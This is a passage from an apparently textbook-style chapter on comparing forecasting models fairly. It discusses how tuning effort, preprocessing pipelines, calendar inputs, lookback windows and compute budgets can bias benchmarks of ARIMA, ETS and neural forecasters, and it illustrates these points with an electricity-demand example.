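Defenders of neural forecasting can object that a transformer with somebody else's settings and an arbitrary number of training steps is handicapped as unfairly as an ARIMA restricted to five lags or 200 values. Once researchers started to take baselines seriously, some put more care into the baseline than into the network.

The imbalance can arise unintentionally. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) uses automatic procedures to choose the components of ETS, the lag orders of ARIMA and the smoothing parameters of Theta. It runs the neural models in fixed configurations of roughly similar capacity, except for the transformers, which use the settings their developers recommended. Each choice is normal practice, but the statistical models end up adapting their structure to the data while the networks do not. This puts the networks at a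 disadvantage on the best-use question, and the size of that disadvantage is unknown until someone tunes them.

Poor training can also make a network look worse than its design deserves. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small network, gradient-boosted trees and classical baselines on M4 data at five frequencies and with different amounts of history. A classical method had the lowest error in nine of ten combinations. The researchers had pretrained the network and the trees on artificial series, and pretraining failed on the hourly data at every length of history. They traced the failure to a lack of daily cycles in the artificial series. Adding these cycles cut the error of both models by 43–63% when they forecast without further training. Someone who saw only the first hourly scores might have blamed the architecture. Further training on the real data did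 not always help. With short histories, a fixed 300 steps made the pretrained model less accurate.

A common way around this problem is to take each network's scores from the paper that introduced it. Xu and colleagues do this for many of the pretrained forecasters, assuming that developers try to show their own models at their best. The assumption is reasonable, and using published scores protects the networks from careless tuning by a rival. But the developers may have run five tuning trials or hundreds, and papers often do not report the number. In the position paper *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) attribute the steady stream of new architectures that each beat all the earlier ones to inconsistent benchmarking of this kind.

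Letting a new method's developers decide what counts as fair is also risky. Saqur and colleagues give the example of N-BEATS, whose developers reported M4 results for an average of many networks. A later paper compared its own model with a single N-BEATS network, in the name of fairness. This rule is sensible for the architecture question, since averaging can improve almost any model, but for the best-use question it removes part of the N-BEATS method. The later model's developers stood to gain from the stricter rule, and readers cannot know whether they would have adopted it otherwise.

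In the electricity example, the analyst can avoid most of these disputes by writing down how much tuning each method will get, then running each one twice, once with default settings and once after tuning on the same validation period. Comparing the tuned versions shows which method forecasts better when both are used well. The default runs show what a user with no time for tuning would get. Comparing tuned ARIMA with an untuned transformer is normally worthless, but it is the right comparison if the company employs someone who knows ARIMA well, has nobody who can tune a network, and does not plan to hire anyone who can.

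## Giving every model the same data and preparation

Two well-tuned models can still receive different data. Analysts usually preprocess a series before giving it to a neural network. They rescale it, remove its trend or seasonal pattern, add information such as the day of the week, and decide how far back the model can look. A fixed sequence of these steps is called a pipeline. Giving every model the same pipeline is often unfair, because some models already do part of this preparation themselves and others do none.

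### Five transformations and their inverses

Each of these transformations changes the data before the model receives them, and each has an inverse that turns the model's output back into ordinary forecasts:

| Transformation | Applied to the data | Inverse, applied to the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling (z-score) | $w_t = (y_t-\mu)/\sigma$ | $\hat{y}_{T+k} = \sigma\hat{w}_{T+k}+\mu$ |
| Differencing | $w_t = y_t-y_{t-1}$ | $\hat{y}_{T+k} = y_T+\hat{w}_{T+1}+\dots+\hat{w}_{T+k}$ |
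| Seasonal differencing | $w_t = y_t-y_{t-m}$ | $\hat{y}_{T+k} = \hat{y}_{T+k-m}+\hat{w}_{T+k}$ |
| Box-Cox | $w_t = (y_t^{\lambda}-1)/\lambda$, or $\ln y_t$ if $\lambda=0$ | $\hat{y}_{T+k} = (\lambda\hat{w}_{T+k}+1)^{1/\lambda}$, or $e^{\hat{w}_{T+k}}$ if $\lambda=0$ |
| Reversible instance normalisation | $w_t = (y_t-\mu_x)/\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\epsilon}$ | $\hat{y}_{T+k} = \hat{w}_{T+k}\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\epsilon}+\mu_x$ |

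Here $y_t$ is an observation, $w_t$ is its transformed value, $T$ is the forecast origin, $k$ is the number of steps ahead and $m$ is the length of the seasonal cycle. Hats mark forecasts. The training data have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a single lookback window has mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Scaling puts series of different sizes on a common scale. The district that uses 100 megawatt-hours in every weekday hour and 80 in every weekend hour has a mean of 94.3 and a standard deviation of 9.0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns weekday hours into 0.63 and weekend hours into −1.58. Ordinary linear regression gives the same forecasts with or without scaling. Scaling matters much more for a neural network, because the size of its training steps depends on the size of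 its inputs. The mean and standard deviation have to come from the training period alone, since including the test period would be leakage.

Differencing, which ARIMA uses to remove drift, replaces each value with its change since the previous one. To undo it, the analyst adds the forecast changes to the last observation, so the errors in those changes add up. If every forecast change is 0.5 megawatt-hours too high, the forecast for the 24th hour is 12 megawatt-hours too high. If every forecast change is zero, the result is the naive forecast.

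Seasonal differencing replaces each value with its change since the same point in the previous cycle. With a cycle of 168 hours, the district's series becomes all zeros, and forecasting zero gives the seasonal naive forecast. Because the power company forecasts only 24 hours ahead, undoing the differencing always adds the predicted change to a real observation from a week earlier, so errors do not accumulate. Forecasts more than one full cycle ahead have to build on earlier forecasts.

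The Box-Cox transformation is for series whose swings grow with their level. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the shape of the series unchanged, setting it to 0 gives the logarithm, and software usually estimates a value from the training data. If a district's demand grows from a range of 80–100 to a range of 160–200, its swings double, but on the log scale they stay at 0.22. Reversing the transformation can greatly magnify forecast errors. A forecast that is 0.1 too high on the log scale ends up 10.5% too high, and one that is 3 too high ends up at 20 times the correct value.

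Reversible instance normalisation scales each lookback window by that window's own mean and standard deviation. Suppose a factory opens in the district and adds 50 megawatt-hours to every hourly value. With the old mean and standard deviation, the new values become 6.17 and 3.95, far outside the range on which the network trained. Normalising a two-week window from after the opening gives 0.63 and −1.58 again, and the inverse adds the new mean, 144.3, back to the forecasts. The drawback is that the normalised input omits the level, which makes forecasts less accurate if busy and quiet periods follow different patterns.

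Results for this last method are mixed. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRecipe*, a benchmark of neural network components, found that the method improved accuracy on many long-horizon datasets but reduced it on Californian road-traffic data. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025), added the method to Crossformer, a transformer model. The mean squared error fell from 0.537 to 0.322 on one dataset from electrical transformers, but rose from 0.276 to 0.453 on an artificial chaotic system.

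### When a transformation helps

The value of differencing depends just as much on the series. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, tested this on artificial data, because there they could control what kind of trend and season each series had. They combined 18 kinds of series with ten options (no transformation and nine others), five models and three horizons, and scored 35,099 forecasts. The average MASE for some of the combinations was:

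| Type of series | Untransformed | Differenced | Seasonally differenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, without trend or season | 0.88 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Random walks | 2.46 | 2.51 | 3.75 |
| Fixed trends | 2.79 | 2.08 | 1.02 |
| Fixed seasonal pattern | 3.32 | 4.34 | 0.94 |

Differencing a series that does not need it adds noise. If the values are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, their differences have variance $2\sigma^2$, because each difference contains two random values.

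Seasonal differencing also produced large gains because none of the five models had a seasonal term, even though the weekly series had a 52-week cycle. The gradient-boosted trees, for instance, used only the last 12 weeks as input. Seasonal differencing gave these models the value from a year earlier, which they could not otherwise use. The ARIMA model, however, already differenced its input once, so the same transformation meant its data were differenced twice.

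### Structural preprocessing bias

Well-known forecasting models differ widely in how much preparation they contain:

| Model | Preparation inside the model |
|---|---|
| ARIMA | differencing and seasonal differencing |
| ETS | running estimates of level, trend and season |
| Theta | removal of the season and the trend |
| PatchTST, iTransformer | normalisation of each window |
| DLinear, Autoformer | split into a moving average and a remainder |
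| Informer, plain multilayer perceptron | none |

In *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (October 2026), Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz use the term "structural preprocessing bias" for the distortion that arises when some models have suitable preparation, inside or outside the model, and others have to forecast less favourable data. A benchmark then measures access to preparation as well as model quality.

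They tested 11 models on 29,000 series from the M4 competition, 24,000 of them quarterly. Each pipeline had four possible steps, always in the same order: Box-Cox, seasonal differencing, differencing and scaling. Box-Cox has to come first because it needs positive values, and differencing produces negative ones. Switching each step on or off gives 16 pipelines, and about 5.1 million experiments in all. Linear regression, the boosted trees (XGBoost) and the networks trained globally. Chronos2-Synth is a pretrained forecaster that had trained only on artificial series, which rules out earlier contact with the M4 data. The table gives the MASE of each model when all series go through the same pipeline:

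| Model | Raw data | Scaled | Differenced | Differenced and scaled | Best of the 16 pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| ETS | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.40 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| Theta | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.22 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.34 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 31.88 | 4.86 | 3.10 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
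| N-BEATS | 4.65 | 4.86 | 5.91 | 5.80 | 2.53 |
| TimesNet | 2.65 | 2.54 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 2.45 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.48 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 5.51 | 3.12 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Chronos2-Synth | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.09 |

On raw data, the perceptron does far worse than ETS, with a MASE of 31.88 against 2.25. If all models receive differenced and scaled data, the perceptron beats ETS, with 2.21 against 2.34. If each model gets its best pipeline, ETS wins narrowly, with 2.18 against 2.21. Someone could publish any of these results as a fair comparison.

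Many benchmarks only scale the data. In this table, scaling alone gives ETS its lowest error but leaves the perceptron with more than twice its lowest error. A shared pipeline with differencing has the opposite bias. It makes Theta, TimesNet and PatchTST less accurate because they already have their own ways of handling a changing level.

The score of 31.88 overstates the effect of missing transformations. Padilha and colleagues also trained each network separately on every series, and the perceptron then scored 2.94 on raw data. Most of the extra error must therefore have come from training one network on unscaled series of very different sizes. When the perceptron was trained separately on each series, differencing and scaling did not help (3.00), but Box-Cox followed by differencing did (2.58). The errors of the perceptron trained on all series together also have a standard deviation of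 117 across series, so a minority of very bad forecasts probably dominates the average.

Combining transformations was even worse than leaving them out. With Box-Cox and both kinds of differencing, the MASE of ETS rose to 27, and that of linear regression to about $10^{37}$. Many of the M4 series are not seasonal, so seasonal differencing only added noise to them, and inverting the Box-Cox transformation then magnified the errors. An automated benchmark includes such forecasts in its averages, even though nobody would use them in practice.

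#### Gains that depend on hindsight

The abstract reports that choosing the best pipeline for each series improves accuracy by about 27% to 87%, depending on the model. ETS is at the low end, the perceptron at 59% and Informer at 87%. These figures come from an oracle, which picks whichever of the 16 pipelines had the lowest error on each series' test data, information a forecaster would not have.

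Part of such a gain is luck. Suppose that all 16 pipelines are equally good for some series, and that their test errors vary independently and evenly between 1 and 3. An average pipeline then has an error of 2. The expected lowest error among the 16 is

$$1+\frac{2}{17}\approx 1.12$$

so the oracle would show a 44% gain although there is nothing to choose between the pipelines. Real pipelines often fail on the same series, which makes the effect smaller. But a quarterly series has only eight values in its test period, so chance still has plenty of room. The oracle also favours models whose errors vary a lot from one pipeline to the next. That may be one reason why the perceptron's oracle score, 1.13, is so much better than the 1.44 of ETS.

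The best single pipeline for each model gives a more realistic estimate of the gain. It is also chosen using test errors, but luck has little effect on a single choice made across 29,000 series. With it, ETS gains 3%, ARIMA 6%, PatchTST 10%, and linear regression and XGBoost 21% each. The true benefit of choosing well for each series probably lies between these figures and the oracle's.

Padilha and colleagues acknowledge that the table does not rank the models at their best. They left the networks untuned and gave each one a lookback of about one season. For quarterly data, this meant the networks had to forecast the next eight values from the previous four, while ETS could use the whole history.

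### Calendar inputs and parameters for single series

Networks also differ in the information they receive. A calendar input gives the hour, the weekday or the date that belongs to each value. iTransformer uses such inputs by default, while PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer do not, as Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, point out. An earlier version of their paper, from December 2025, had the title *What Matters in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting?*. They ran each model with and without calendar inputs and kept its other settings the same. The mean squared errors at 96 steps ahead on two of their four datasets were:

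| Model | Calendar by default | Solar power, without | Solar power, with | Road traffic, without | Road traffic, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | yes | 0.221 | 0.197 | 0.444 | 0.409 |
| PatchTST | no | 0.225 | 0.196 | 0.383 | 0.355 |
| DLinear | no | 0.285 | 0.246 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| Crossformer | no | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.540 | 0.548 |

With the default settings on the solar data, iTransformer has an error of 0.197 and PatchTST 0.225, so iTransformer seems 12% better. When both models get the same inputs, their errors are within 2% of each other. The calendar inputs probably matter so much because the lookback window was short. The solar data have a value every ten minutes, so 96 steps cover only 16 hours, less than one daily cycle.

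A second difference is that some networks that appear to be global also learn a few parameters for each series, such as a short list of numbers that the network receives along with that series' past values. Moretti and colleagues call these models hybrid. TimeMixer, a network made of perceptrons, has such parameters in its normalisation step. Papers often do not discuss these parameters, so a reader has to search the code for them.

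On household electricity data, these parameters reduced TimeMixer's error from 0.180 to 0.151. Adding similar ones to iTransformer, which has none by default, reduced its error from 0.154 to 0.139. TimeMixer therefore narrowly wins a comparison of the default versions, 0.151 to 0.154, even though iTransformer is clearly better when both models have the parameters and when neither does. On the traffic data, however, the parameters made all four models in the experiment less accurate. They also make it harder to forecast a new series, because the network has not learned any for it.

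Moretti and colleagues then gave the networks both calendar inputs and series-specific parameters, and tuned them. On the electricity data, a perceptron with reversible instance normalisation had an error of 0.129, the same as TimeMixer and 3% above PatchTST's 0.125. PatchTST had a larger lead on the traffic data, with an error of 0.345 compared with the perceptron's 0.376. Equal inputs therefore removed much, but not all, of the apparent advantage of elaborate designs.

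#### The forecasting model card

To make such differences visible, they propose that every paper include a forecasting model card, a short form that describes how a model works and what it receives. They filled one in for PatchTST on the electricity data. The last column does the same for ARIMA in the power company's case:

| Field | PatchTST | ARIMA for the 300 districts |
|---|---|---|
| Input window | 336 steps | none; uses the chosen history |
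| Can forecast series absent from training | yes | no, needs a new fit |
| Missing values | no special treatment | gaps allowed, if the software supports them |
| Global, local or hybrid | global | local |
| Scaling and other transformations | scaling per series, then normalisation of each window | differencing inside the model |
| Calendar or other outside inputs | none | none, unless the analyst adds holidays |
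| How it processes time | transformer layers on short segments; cost grows with the square of their number | weighted sums of past values and errors |
| Links between series | none | none |

The card takes almost no effort to fill in, and it would have made both mismatches described above visible. It has no field for the number of tuning trials or the rule for ending training, although readers need both to judge whether a comparison was fair.

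### The lookback window as a tuned setting

Most recent papers on long-horizon forecasting use a lookback window of 96 steps for every model and dataset, a habit that spread with iTransformer. This window covers four days of hourly values but only one day of 15-minute values. In the electricity example, the 96 hours before a Saturday run from Tuesday to Friday, and those before a Friday run from Monday to Thursday. If all weekdays are alike, a network without calendar inputs receives the same numbers in both cases, so it cannot forecast the drop at the weekend.

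Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the window instead. For each combination of model, dataset and horizon, they ran 20 trials, searching over windows of 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 steps along with the model's other settings. They kept the version with the lowest validation error.

Changing the length of the input window can reverse a ranking. On weather data, Crossformer was clearly better than TimeMixer with 96 steps of input, but worse with 336. Abdelmalak and colleagues retuned the other settings at each length, so poor tuning at one length is unlikely to explain the reversal.

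Fixing the window at 96 steps also favours channel-dependent networks, which read all the series in a dataset at once, over channel-independent networks, which forecast each series from its own past. A window of 96 steps was best in only 11% of cases for channel-independent networks, while 96 or 192 steps was best in 55% of cases for channel-dependent ones. A network that can use other series apparently needs less history from each. With tuned windows, the channel-independent PatchTST had the best average rank of ten model versions, 2.14, while iTransformer averaged 5.86.

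That ranking is less certain than the finding about windows. PatchTST came first on three of seven datasets, but on two of them its scores came from another paper because the researchers' own runs needed too much memory. On the third, its error was 0.422 and DLinear's was 0.423. Twenty trials were also too few in some cases. DLinear's error on the weather data was 0.374 at 96 steps ahead and 0.210 at 192, although the shorter horizon should be easier to forecast.

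Developers of a new method can also introduce unequal windows. Abdelmalak and colleagues give the example of IRPA, a 2025 method whose developers tried windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for their own model but kept all competing models at 96.

### Three rules applied to the electricity data

#### An identical pipeline

Under the first rule, the power company's analyst prepares the data once and gives every model the result. If the analyst only scales the data, ARIMA can still difference it, but a plain transformer has no similar step to help it when a factory opens and demand jumps. If the preparation includes weekly differencing, the transformer benefits, but an ARIMA that also takes weekly differences may difference the data twice. The rule works well for models with the same internal preparation. For example, the analyst can test whether attention is useful by comparing the transformer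 with an otherwise identical copy that uses simpler layers in place of attention.

#### Each model's own pipeline

Under the second rule, each model gets the preparation its developers recommend. This is closer to how people use the models, and it avoids obvious mistakes such as training a perceptron on unscaled data. But the developers chose their settings for other datasets, and their defaults may include extra information, such as the calendar data in iTransformer's.

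The analyst can fix the second problem by following the best-use rule of equal information, which lets every model use any fact known at midnight. These facts include public holidays, which the company knows years ahead, and tonight's weather forecast, but not tomorrow's actual temperature. ARIMA can include holidays as regression terms. Standard ETS cannot include them, so the analyst would first estimate the effect of holidays by regression, subtract it from the data, fit ETS to the remainder and add the effect back to the forecasts.

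#### A pipeline chosen on the validation period

The third rule treats preparation as one more setting to tune. Each model gets a list of sensible options and the same number of candidates, and the analyst keeps the candidate with the lowest error on the validation period. For two of the models, the lists could be:

| Model | Options | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | logarithm or not; daily or weekly period; holidays or not; history of 8, 26 or 73 weeks | 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 |
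| Transformer | weekly differencing or not; window normalisation or not; calendar inputs or not; lookback of 168, 336 or 672 hours | 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 |

This is the best of the three rules for the best-use question, because each model can use the preparation it needs and all models get the same number of attempts. Computing time can still differ when the number of candidates is equal, since one training run of the transformer may take far longer than one ARIMA fit.

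Malla and Hu provide some evidence that choosing the transformation by validation works. They measured how far each strategy's error exceeded an oracle's. Choosing on held-out data roughly halved this gap compared with any fixed rule, and it also did better than using statistical tests for trends. Always differencing was the worst strategy. The advantage may be overstated, because they chose the transformation using errors on the last four weeks, the shortest held-out horizon, and those weeks also appear to be part of the test data.

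The analyst must also decide whether to choose one pipeline for all districts or a separate one for each. The validation period has 73 days, so a common choice for all 300 districts rests on 21,900 forecasts per candidate. The districts share the same holidays and much of the same weather, so these forecasts provide less information than 21,900 independent ones, but they should still be enough to separate good pipelines from bad ones. A separate choice for each district rests on only 73 forecasts per candidate, and with 24 candidates the winner may have won by luck. That luck leaves the district with a worse pipeline but, unlike the oracle's luck, does not inflate the test score. A compromise is to sort the districts into a few groups, such as industrial and residential, using only the training data, and choose one pipeline per model for each group.

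## Matching computing time and tuning effort

Giving ARIMA and the transformer 24 candidate pipelines each equalises the number of attempts but not the computing time. To match effort, the analyst first has to choose a unit for measuring it, and this choice can change which model wins.

### Units of effort

| Unit | What the rule holds equal | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | updates of the weights | large networks and large batches, because each step does more work |
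| Epochs | passes over the training windows | small batches, because each pass contains more updates |
| Arithmetic operations | additions and multiplications | models that need few operations but run them slowly |
| Wall-clock time | time from start to finish | models with fast software that suits the hardware |
| Money | cost of the machines | models that run on cheap hardware |
| Tuning trials | training runs with different settings | models with long runs, or with few settings that matter |

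Steps and epochs can be matched only between networks, because ETS and ARIMA do not train on batches of windows. Even between networks, matching them can mislead. In the electricity example, with batches of 256 windows, one epoch takes about 13,950 steps over all 300 districts and 47 over a single district. With a limit of 10,000 steps, the global transformer would stop before it had used all its data once, while a network for one district would go through its data more than 200 times. With a limit of ten epochs, the global transformer would get about 139,500 updates and the single-district network 470.

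Counting operations avoids this problem. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, two to compute the forecast and four to compute the update. The linear model has 8,088 parameters, so it needs about 49,000 operations per window. If the transformer splits the two weeks into 14 one-day segments and applies its 2 million weights to each, it needs about 168 million operations, or 3,500 times as many. But it would not take 3,500 times as long, because the linear model is so small that it leaves most of a graphics processor idle. Recurrent networks are slow for the number of operations they need, because they must process the hours in order.

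Sprangers and colleagues show how much a limit on training steps can affect a comparison. They trained NHITS, a small network that works at several time resolutions, for 300 steps on hourly M4 series. With the full history, its MASE was 1.412, against 1.195 for seasonal naive. In ten of their 30 repetitions, they also trained it for 1,000 steps, and its MASE was 1.192, against 1.188 for seasonal naive in the same repetitions. NHITS looked clearly worse than seasonal naive after 300 steps and about equal after 1,000, although only the number of steps changed.

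On hourly data, the run with more steps cut the error by 16–23% when each series had at least 144 observations. At the other frequencies, it raised the error by up to 5.3% for most of the shorter histories, probably because the network had begun to fit noise. No single number of steps suits every dataset, which is one reason to use a stopping rule.

### Processor time and GPU time

The transformer trains on a graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of simple calculations at once. ARIMA usually runs on one core of an ordinary processor, which does only a few at a time. No fixed rate converts hours on one device into hours on the other, because the GPU's speed advantage depends on details of the method. An hour on the GPU might equal 50 hours on a core for the transformer, but the GPU might be no faster for ARIMA, which calculates its forecast errors in order, each from the ones before.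 Auto-AR, the long autoregression from Xu and colleagues, can make good use of a GPU because its equation has no past errors, so it can process all the time steps together.

Running every method on the same device makes their training times comparable. Gilpin (2023), in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems and timed the training of each method on a single ordinary processor. Methods that took longer to train tended to have lower errors, but the correlation was only −0.31. Reservoir computers, which keep their internal weights random and fit only a linear output layer, were competitive despite taking about a hundredth as long to train as the best networks. These times overstate how long a transformer would take to train on a GPU.

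Another way to convert GPU time into CPU time is to compare rental prices. If a CPU core costs €0.04 an hour and a GPU €2, one GPU-hour costs as much as 50 core-hours. This ratio changes with market prices, however, and a company that already owns an idle GPU pays little more than the electricity to use it.

Equal spending can still be a poor rule. Suppose automatic ARIMA takes 40 seconds per district. The 300 districts then take 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 processor-hours, which cost €0.13. The same money buys four minutes on the GPU. If the transformer runs at 20 steps per second, it completes 4,800 steps in that time, about a third of one epoch. If the analyst instead sets the budget high enough to train the transformer, the rest of ARIMA's share can only go toward trying more candidate models, because a finished fit does not improve with more time.

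Elapsed time also depends on how many devices the analyst uses. The 300 ARIMA fits are independent, so 32 cores can finish them in under seven minutes, although the total processor time is still 3.3 hours. A reported running time is therefore hard to interpret without the number and type of devices.

### Converting 900 seconds into steps

Between networks that all run on the same GPU, equal time is a workable rule. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, used it to train 19 neural architectures on 11 datasets. They wanted to know how much the forecasts of equally accurate networks differ, so they needed many networks with comparable training. Their procedure has four steps:

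1. They run each combination of architecture, dataset and data format briefly on a GPU that does nothing else, and measure its speed in steps per second.
2. They multiply the speed by 900 to get the number of steps that fit into 15 minutes.
3. They cap this number at 250 epochs, so that a fast network does not go over a short series thousands of times.
4. If a method trains a separate model for each target series, they divide the steps among those models.

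As a formula, the number of steps for each model is

$$S = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\left(900\,r,\; 250\left\lceil \frac{N}{b}\right\rceil\right)$$

where $r$ is the speed in steps per second, $N$ the number of training windows, $b$ the batch size and $M$ the number of separate models. The brackets around $N/b$ mean rounding up.

Fixing the number of steps in advance makes a run easier to reproduce than stopping it after 900 seconds. If another program slows the machine down, a run with a time limit completes fewer steps and produces a different network. A run with a step limit takes longer but produces the same network, apart from small numerical differences.

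Because of the cap, the rule does not always equalise time. For a dataset with 800 training windows and a batch size of 32, one epoch is 25 steps, so the cap is 6,250 steps. A network that runs at 40 steps per second reaches it after 156 seconds. On short series, the rule therefore gives fast networks the same number of epochs instead of the same amount of time.

In the electricity example, the transformer runs 20 steps per second, so it completes 18,000 steps, or 1.3 epochs. If the analyst trained a separate transformer for each district, each would get 18,000 / 300 = 60 steps, which is also 1.3 epochs of its own data. Both versions use the same computing time, but 60 updates from random weights are far too few to train a transformer. Dividing a total budget this way is fair, and it prevents a method from getting 300 times the computing time by being split into 300 models. With many series,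 though, it strongly favours global networks. Albini and colleagues had at most eight targets in a dataset, so this affected their results much less.

The 900 seconds apply to a single training run, and Albini and colleagues did up to 80 runs for each architecture and data format. They tried two learning rates (which set the size of each weight update), two batch sizes and, where the data allowed it, two lookback windows, with ten random starting points for each combination. They fixed some other settings for every network and left the rest at the software's defaults. Training and evaluation took about 3,000 GPU-hours in total. The study included no statistical baselines, so there was no need to compare GPU time with CPU time.

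### Deadlines

A time limit can also represent a real deadline. *ForecastPFN* (Dooley, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early pretrained forecaster, trained only on artificial series, and compared it with ten other methods. The methods that needed training had between 1 and 120 seconds to do it. The clock ran only during training, after the data had loaded. If a method had no forecast ready in time, the paper used a forecast of zeros for it.

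Some methods could not meet the shorter limits. The table gives the share of runs that finished in time for ARIMA, for Prophet, which fits trend and seasonal curves, and for FEDformer, a transformer:

| Time limit | 1 second | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 10% | 77% | 89% | 93% | 100% |
| Prophet | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FEDformer | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

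These percentages must be success rates, although the original caption describes them as failures. They rise to 100% as the limit grows, and the text describes ARIMA as the method that struggled most with short limits.

ForecastPFN had the lowest squared error most often at every time limit up to 30 seconds. But at one second, nine out of ten ARIMA forecasts were rows of zeros, which don't measure ARIMA's accuracy. If an ARIMA model wasn't fitted in time, a company would use yesterday's forecast or a naive one. Replacing the zeros with a seasonal naive forecast would have made the test fairer, since naive forecasts need no training and often came second at the shortest limits.

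Whether such a limit is fair depends on the use. Dooley and colleagues mention software that shows people instant forecasts while they browse their data, for which one second is a reasonable limit. The power company forecasts once a night, so it gains nothing from getting a forecast in one second instead of 40.

### Equal numbers of trials

Researchers usually match tuning effort by giving every model the same number of trials. Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, did this for nine networks that forecast hourly prices 4 and 24 hours ahead. The data covered 12 assets across cryptocurrencies, currency pairs and share indices. Each network had five trials per asset class and horizon, all on one representative asset, for a total of 270 trials. Saidd then fixed the best settings and trained each network on every asset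 and horizon from three random starting points. Only these 648 final runs count towards the ranking. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest error in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon, and PatchTST had the second-best average rank.

Saidd argues that longer tuning on such noisy data could pick settings that suit only a passing state of the market, which is a sensible concern. Saidd's second argument for the small five-trial budget is weaker. It relies on the final runs, where the architecture explained 99.9% of the variance in error and the random starting point at most 0.04%. But each network's settings were fixed in these runs, so they cannot show how much the settings matter. If five trials left a network with poor settings, Saidd's analysis would attribute the resulting error to its architecture. Saidd concedes that five trials may miss a network's best settings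 and that more trials might change the order in the middle of the ranking.

The study includes no ARIMA, ETS or naive forecast. On average, the networks predicted the direction of the price correctly 50.08% of the time, about the same as chance. The study ranks networks under one tuning rule but does not show whether any of them is worth using on these prices.

#### Search spaces of different sizes

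Five trials cover a much larger share of the search space for some networks than for others. Excluding the learning rate and batch size, which every network has, the settings that Saidd lists allow 8 combinations for TimesNet, 12 for PatchTST and 160 for Autoformer. Five different trials therefore cover 63% of the combinations for TimesNet and 3% for Autoformer.

This seems unfair to Autoformer, but a large space is not always hard to search. If a share $p$ of all combinations is good enough, the probability that $n$ random trials include at least one of them is

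$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The result of this formula does not depend on the size of the search space. If half of the combinations are good, five trials have a 97% probability of finding one, whether there are 8 combinations or 160. If only 5% are good, the probability is 23%. Giving each model the same number of trials is therefore fair when good settings are about equally common for each, which nobody knows before tuning. Saidd's search method uses earlier trials to choose later ones, but five trials provide little information for those choices, so the formula is a reasonable guide.

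Among the networks that Albini and colleagues trained, $p$ varied greatly between datasets. For electricity demand in Tasmania, 876 of 2,160 networks had a validation MASE within 5% of the best, compared with only 135 for New South Wales. Five random picks would have a 93% chance of including such a network for Tasmania but only a 28% chance for New South Wales, where it would take 47 picks to reach 95%. Five trials can therefore be enough for one dataset but too few for another, although the shares for a single architecture will differ because these pools mix 19 architectures.

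Narrow search ranges can also hide earlier tuning. Saidd took the ranges from common configurations in the literature, and the range for PatchTST includes only one network width. Other researchers had already done part of the tuning for well-known models. A new model lacks this advantage, so the same five trials leave it less well tuned.

Another approach is to tune the same setting for every method. Gilpin tuned only the lookback window or its nearest equivalent, such as the number of lags in an autoregression, and left everything else at the published defaults. The choice of setting then matters a lot. Gilpin points out that a recurrent network or transformer with a window of one step cannot use the past. He suggests that this may explain why such models did badly in some earlier tests on chaotic systems.

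Each automatic ARIMA search compares many models, so it is not obvious what counts as one trial. Because the search uses only the training data, the analyst can reasonably count the whole search as one trial, as long as the 40 seconds include all of it.

Setting an equal number of trials also favours different models than setting equal computing time. If a trial covering all districts takes two hours for the transformer and two minutes for the linear model, 24 trials take 48 hours for the transformer and 48 minutes for the linear model. In 48 hours, the linear model could have 1,440 trials.

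### Error as a function of the budget

The analyst can report how well each model is likely to perform at many budgets rather than just one. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to do this for language models without extra training runs. The method uses the scores from trials the researcher has already run to estimate the expected best validation score after $n$ random trials.

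They wrote the formula for scores where higher is better. For forecast errors, sort the validation errors from $K$ trials from the lowest, $e_1$, to the highest, $e_K$. The best of $n$ random draws is $e_j$ or worse only if all $n$ draws are $e_j$ or worse, which has a probability of $((K-j+1)/K)^n$. Subtracting the probability that the best draw is worse than $e_j$ gives the weight of $e_j$ in the expected lowest error:

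$$\hat{E}_n=\sum_{j=1}^{K} e_j\left[\left(\frac{K-j+1}{K}\right)^n-\left(\frac{K-j}{K}\right)^n\right]$$

This formula draws with replacement, so it can pick the same trial twice. Even with $n = K$, some of the draws miss the best trial, and the estimate is too pessimistic. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this bias exists for any $n$ above 1, unless all trials score the same, and gave an unbiased version that draws without replacement:

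$$\hat{E}_n=\sum_{j=1}^{K} e_j\,\binom{K-j}{n-1}\Big/\binom{K}{n}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $n$ trials in which $e_j$ is the lowest error.

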